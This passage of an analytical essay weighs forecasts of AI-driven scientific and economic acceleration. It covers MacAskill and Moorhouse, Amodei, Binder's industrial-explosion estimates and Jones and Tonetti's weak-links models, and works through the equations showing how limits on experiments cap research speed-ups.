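Current public programmes are much smaller than these surges. The White House executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission*, published in November 2025, directed the US Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers, scientific data, AI models and robotic laboratories. The department had 240 days to review which robotic laboratories and production facilities could run AI-directed experiments, and 270 days to try to demonstrate the system on at least one scientific problem. It wants to double the productivity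 and impact of American research within a decade, which would require growth of about 7% a year. NASA's workforce grew 55% a year in the early 1960s.

In December 2025 the department announced investments of more than $320 million for the mission, less than 0.05% of what the four technology companies planned to spend in 2026. Ginkgo won a $47 million contract for an automated laboratory with 97 instruments at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, about $500,000 per instrument. The European Commission started a similar programme, RAISE, with €107 million. These programmes could show which methods work, but they won't add much to the world's capacity to run experiments.

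### Robots that build robots

People who expect physical limits to matter little think AI could end the shortage of workers and equipment. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes an "industrial explosion", in which robots build factories that make more robots. AI would first design the robots and manage the people who build them. As robots took over more of the work, the number of human workers would stop limiting production.

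Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast this could go. A simple version of the calculation has one industry whose product can serve as either a material or a machine. Suppose it uses up a fraction a of its output as materials and to replace worn-out machines, and needs machines worth b dollars for each dollar of annual output. If it reinvests everything else, its growth rate is

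g = (1 − a) / b,

and it doubles every (ln 2)/g years. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.7, for example, g is 0.71 per year and the doubling time is about a year. If the industry needs twice as much machinery for the same output, the doubling time is two years.

Binder did the calculation for 402 industries, using the US government's 2017 tables of what each one buys from the others. He found that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year, or in well under two years if construction delays are included. If its owners consumed half of the output and reinvested the rest, the doubling time would be 20 months.

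The start would be much slower, because today's economy has few robots and few of the machines that make them. Binder estimates that total output would first double after several years, and electricity generation after about four. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a rougher example, in which automated factories can copy themselves in two years and spend three-quarters of their capacity doing so. Their number would then double about every two and a half years. The paper also suggests that advanced technology might eventually reach doubling times of days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their biomass in less than a week. But flies eat food that other organisms have made, so they are a poor guide to an economy that has to mine, refine and transport its materials.

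The most basic objection is that the necessary robots don't exist. Binder assumes AI that can do any job a person can do remotely, and accepts that current systems aren't close. He argues that such an AI could also operate robots, because remote work already includes spatial reasoning and real-time control, and because people have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines since the 1940s. This argument is reasonable for tasks that people can do remotely, but weaker for those that depend on touch, like handling the fuel capsules in the fusion laboratory.

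The tables may also miss bottlenecks, because they record averages for whole industries, and a shortage of a single product can hold up many others. ASML is the only company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and it sold 44 of them in 2024. Doubling that number would require more of the specialised mirrors and lasers inside them, which also come from very few suppliers. AI might find substitutes, but growth would then depend on new technology, which Binder's calculation is meant to exclude.

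Some tasks may still need people. Binder replies that if people had to do one in 20 tasks, production could grow 20-fold before running out of workers, since everyone could move to those tasks. But they would have to learn them first. About 95% of the novices in Hong's trial hadn't completed the core tasks after eight weeks, so moving millions of office workers into skilled manual jobs would take time, even with much better instruction.

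Governments could also slow or forbid the process. Binder expects at least one country to allow it, because that country would soon become far richer than the others. But the others could restrict its imports of chips and machine tools, which it would need most at the beginning.

A tenfold increase in experiments wouldn't require an industrial explosion. Buying $8.5 trillion of equipment over five years would take about 1% of the world's output, and the experiments would then cost about 3% of output a year. At the same prices, a thousandfold increase would cost about $500 trillion a year, three times what the world now produces. For a tenth of output to cover that, the economy would have to grow about 30-fold, or five doublings. On Binder's figures, that would probably take most of a decade after the first AI that could do all human jobs, because the first doubling would be slow.

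## How much faster could technology as a whole advance?

Forecasts of how fast technology could advance once AI does most of the thinking differ widely. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a century of progress within a decade is more likely than not. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a similar forecast for biology in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) expect AI to make people only slightly richer by 2040 if automation continues as it has in the past. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects an even smaller gain, according to Agrawal and colleagues.

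| Forecast | What it measures | Result | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Technology overall | 100 years of progress in under 10 | More thinking can always make up for a lack of experiments |
| Amodei | Biology and medicine | 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 | AI has better ideas and runs many experiments in parallel |
| Jones and Tonetti, past trends | Income per person | 4% above trend after 20 years, 19% after 40 | People go on doing some essential tasks |
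| Jones and Tonetti, faster machines | Income per person | Growth of almost 10% a year by 2040 | All machines improve as fast as computers have |
| Acemoglu | Output | At most 0.9% higher after 10 years | AI doesn't transform science in that time |

### A century in a decade

On the trends of early 2025, running a model of a given ability took about a tenth as much computing as the year before, and the computing available to run models grew about 2.5-fold a year. AI companies could therefore run 10 × 2.5 = 25 times as many copies each year. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat this as the minimum growth in AI's research effort, because smarter models would add more than extra copies do. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while even in MacAskill and Moorhouse's cautious case, AI's effort grows fivefold a year after it matches that of all human researchers, or about 10 million-fold in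 a decade.

Ten times as much research produces less than ten times as much progress. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, compared the number of researchers with the progress they made. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for decades, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the American economy as a whole, research effort has grown more than 20-fold since the 1930s without making productivity grow any faster. Growth per researcher has halved about every 13 years.

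MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this with much the same equation that economists apply to AI research:

(dA/dt)/A = α × S^λ × A^(−β).

Here, A is the level of technology, measured by how much the economy produces from given inputs, S is research effort, and α is a constant. λ is set at 0.75 to allow for duplicated work, and β at 2.4 because ideas get harder to find. If effort grows by 4% a year, technology improves by 0.75 × 4% / 2.4 = 1.25% a year. Over a century, that would raise productivity about 3.5-fold.

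To fit that century into a decade, progress has to go ten times as fast. Effort first has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or 21.5. It then has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, because ideas also get harder to find ten times as quickly. Over ten years, that growth multiplies effort by another 29, for a total increase of 21.5 × 29, or about 620-fold. If effort grows steadily instead of jumping at the start, it has to rise further. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the increase for this case at about 1,000-fold, though solving the equation exactly gives about 2,700-fold. Their cautious forecast is a 10 million-fold increase, which they calculate would bring more than 300 years of progress in ten years.

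### How the forecast allows for experiments

That calculation treats research as pure thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that laboratory work, equipment and slow trials would hold progress back. They allow for this mainly in a footnote, which splits research effort into cognitive labour, C, and physical labour and equipment, P:

S = C^0.7 × P^0.3.

The 0.7 is the share of research spending that goes to staff. If P stays fixed, raising S 1,000-fold means raising C by a factor of 1,000^(1/0.7), or about 19,000. The main text assumes 10,000 instead. That is a little low, but the forecast of 10 million-fold leaves plenty of room for either. (The text at one point gives the cautious forecast as ten billion-fold, but the paper's table and calculations use 10 million.)

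The form of the equation matters much more than these numbers. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that ρ = 0, which means enough thinking can always make up for a fixed number of experiments, but they don't present evidence for this. With the same weights, research effort could rise at most about 400-fold if ρ were −0.2 and 11-fold if it were −0.5, so no amount of AI could achieve the 1,000-fold increase without more experiments. The weight of 0.7 is also probably too high, since research staff spend much of their time on hands-on work.

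In another footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a model in which progress increasingly has to wait for experiments that run one after another, so its pace rises only with the logarithm of research effort. Ten million times as much effort then makes progress about 13 times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that, on this assumption, the case for a century of progress in a decade no longer seems clear.

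### What if laboratories grow too?

The production function from the first section shows how sensitive the speed-up is to ρ and to the supply of experiments. With equal weights and a fixed supply of experiments, research effort can't exceed 2^(−1/ρ) times today's level. The table below uses this function to calculate research effort in MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation, assuming cognitive labour grows fivefold a year. The last three columns show how many years of ordinary progress would fit into ten years.

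| ρ | Ceiling on effort with fixed experiments | Experiments fixed | Experiments grow tenfold over the decade | Experiments double every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 13 | 28 | 97 |
| −0.2 | 32 | 36 | 64 | 140 |
| 0 | none | 103 | 126 | 176 |

If the world's capacity for experiments stays fixed, technology advances by a century only if ρ is close to 0. At ρ = −1, a 10-million-fold increase in thinking adds three years of progress to the usual ten. But if capacity for experiments doubles every year, technology advances by almost a century even at ρ = −1, because that capacity grows about 1,000-fold over the decade.

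Doubling every year from the start is unrealistic, because even optimistic estimates of how fast robots could build more robots include a slow first few years. A tenfold increase over the decade is more plausible and, with robots, would cost about 3% of the world's output. Technology would then advance about 3 to 13 times as fast as usual, depending on ρ. These speedups leave out the time each experiment takes, so they are probably too high for fields such as medicine.

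### Amodei's limits on intelligence

In his forecast, Amodei uses less mathematics but says more about what experiments involve. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He then asks what would limit them. Cells, animals and machines work at their own speed, and many experiments have to build on earlier ones. Some questions lack data. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few collider results to choose between them. Some systems are too chaotic to predict. Legal restrictions and people's reluctance to change slow progress, and the laws of physics limit what is possible.

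He expects these limits to be tight at first and then to loosen, because AI could develop cell tests that replace animal experiments, or build instruments that collect the missing data. He is optimistic about biology mainly because he thinks more than half of its progress comes from perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or changing living things. The same few scientists often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries could also have come sooner. Biologists first saw the repeated DNA sequences known as CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s, but nobody turned them into a gene-editing tool until 2012.

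The history of CRISPR only partly supports him. In 2005 researchers comparing sequences already in databases noticed that pieces of CRISPR matched the DNA of viruses. A better thinker might have noticed this as soon as the sequences were available. But it took experiments on yoghurt bacteria, published in 2007, to confirm that CRISPR protects bacteria against viruses, and further laboratory work to find all the parts the editing tool needs. AI might have saved many of the 25 years, but not all.

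Amodei doubts that AI could achieve 100 years of biological progress in one year, although he is open to 1,000 years in five to ten years. These views are consistent if the main limit is how long each round of experiments takes. If a round takes three months, one year has room for only four, so almost everything would have to work the first time. Ten years has room for 40 rounds, each of which can include an enormous number of parallel experiments.

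Human trials fit this pattern less well. A typical drug spends 10.5 years in trials and review, so at today's pace not even one round would fit in a decade. Amodei replies that trials are slow partly because many drugs barely work. A trial of a drug with twice the effect needs only about a quarter as many patients, which makes recruitment faster. But a stronger drug wouldn't necessarily shorten the treatment period, which was 18 months in the lecanemab trial. His forecast is therefore more plausible for laboratory discoveries than for approved treatments. Agrawal and colleagues also think it reasonable to discount forecasts by the heads of AI companies, who benefit from them when raising money.

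### Weak links

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) explains why economists tend to expect less. A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times as productive. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones calls these slow tasks weak links because they limit the whole process however much the other tasks improve.

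He estimates how much richer the world would be if AI did all cognitive work at infinite speed. About two-thirds of the economy's income goes to workers, and he assumes that half of this pays for cognitive work, so cognitive work's share of income, s, is one-third. In the same production function, with s as the weight on cognitive work and ρ negative, unlimited cognitive work raises output to (1−s)^(1/ρ) times its old level. If σ = 0.5, then ρ = −1 and output rises to 1/(2/3) = 1.5 times its old level, a gain of 50%. This is the same calculation as for the 12-month research project with four months of thinking.

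The result depends heavily on σ. This table gives the increase in output from unlimited amounts of different kinds of work:

| Work that AI does without limit | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of the economy) | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| Cognitive work (one-third) | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| Half of all work | 35% | 100% | 700% |

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports the 19% figure from the published version of Jones's essay, but describes cognitive labour as half of all inputs. The formula gives 19% for a one-third share at σ = 0.3, so "half" may mean half of labour income.

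All these figures hold everything else constant, including the number of machines and the stock of inventions. Jones and Tonetti's model lets both grow. Either people or machines can do each task, and machines improve faster, so companies gradually give more tasks to machines. Part of the resulting output funds research, which improves the machines further. But people still do the remaining tasks, and with σ at 0.3 those tasks limit how much the automated ones can raise total output.

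In the February 2026 version of Jones and Tonetti's paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), output is 4% above its earlier trend by 2040 and 19% above by 2060. A March revision lowered the 2060 figure to 13%. Jones and Tonetti describe the numbers as preliminary. Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, summarises a talk in which they said that explosive growth might come, but delayed by 75 years.

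These results assume that AI continues the trends of the past 70 years. In another simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as those in the computer industry. Growth then exceeds 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. By about 2060 income becomes infinite, unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income means the model has stopped being realistic, but the simulation shows that weak links don't guarantee slow growth.

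The historical evidence for the model is also fragile. Jones and Tonetti estimated the rate of automation by asking ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and when each was automated, which they call a "heroic measurement". They estimate that machines in private business improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

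### Inventions or income?

According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), experts' economic forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because of when they expect it to arrive. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the gap between the two groups largely to weak links, the tasks that limit total output even when other tasks speed up.

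Some of the gap between the forecasts comes from measuring different things. Mathematicians could prove a century's worth of theorems without raising output much. Output also doesn't measure the value of the healthy years that a cure for Alzheimer's disease would give people. Conversable Economist suggests that gains in health or clean energy could matter more than economic growth. Amodei's forecast could therefore come true while income stayed near the trend that Jones and Tonetti expect.

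MacAskill and Moorhouse can't explain the difference this way, because their equation measures technology by productivity. After their century of progress in ten years, the economy could produce 3.5 times as much from the same inputs. In Jones and Tonetti's first simulation, output is only 4% above trend after 20 years.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that progress depends on the average across fields, so fast progress in mathematics, computer science and computational biology could make up for a lack of progress in medicine or particle physics. Averaging works for counting inventions, but it works less well for output if the economy needs every field to improve, because the slow fields would then hold back growth. They accept in a footnote that a sector can shrink as a share of the economy as it becomes more productive. American farming employed a large share of workers at the start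 of the twentieth century and produced less than 1% of output by the end.

### Does AI automate research first?

In Jones and Tonetti's model, research uses the same mixture of goods and services as the rest of the economy, so AI can't automate research any sooner than it automates building or nursing. This rules out the sequence MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, in which AI first takes over the thinking in research, then designs better robots, which take over the physical work. The model's slow result comes partly from this assumption and partly from the low value of σ.

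Jones can reply that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even though electricity, computers and better scientific instruments all automated parts of research. He suggests that such inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and AI could be the latest of them. If research gets harder as quickly as Bloom and his colleagues found, even a very useful research tool could do no more than keep growth steady.

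The best answer is that none of those inventions could replace a researcher. A microscope makes a biologist more productive, but the number of biologists still limits how much research gets done. An AI that could do all of a biologist's thinking would remove that limit, and robots could later remove the limit on hands-on work. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner than Jones does and growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. That is one blogger's forecast, but Jones and Tonetti's simulation with faster machines shows that their result depends strongly on the speed of automation.

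Economists can still object that new laboratories also depend on weak links, such as training technicians, approving sites and making the few specialised parts that everything else has to wait for. If those tasks stay slow, the number of experiments will grow slowly too, and the first columns of the earlier table will be a better guide than the last.

### More minds or better ones?

All these equations treat cognitive labour as a quantity. In the simplest version, a much better scientist equals a larger number of ordinary ones. But ten thousand average physicists might never have discovered general relativity. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that Einstein and the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan far surpassed students who could calculate equally well.

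A better mind might also get more out of each experiment. If it needs only 1/b as many experiments to learn the same thing, a fixed laboratory does the work of b laboratories. With equal weights, the ceiling on research effort becomes

b × 2^(−1/ρ).

At ρ = −1, more thinking alone can't raise the 2-fold ceiling on the speed-up, but a mind that needs a tenth as many experiments raises it to 20-fold. This is probably the strongest argument against applying economists' estimates of ρ to a superintelligence.

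Sceptics can answer that b has limits too, because a single test provides limited information and small trials usually miss rare side effects. The value of b also differs between fields. It could be large in chemistry, where a good simulator can eliminate most candidates before anyone tests them, and small in ageing research, where the main constraint is waiting for results.

Nobody knows b for an AI far better than the best scientists, but researchers could measure how b changes with ability. They could give students, leading experts and successive AI models the same problem and equipment, and count the experiments each needs to solve it. If the count kept falling as the models improved, today's experimental capacity would support much faster progress than the ceilings suggest. If it soon levelled off, most of the acceleration would have to come from building more laboratories.
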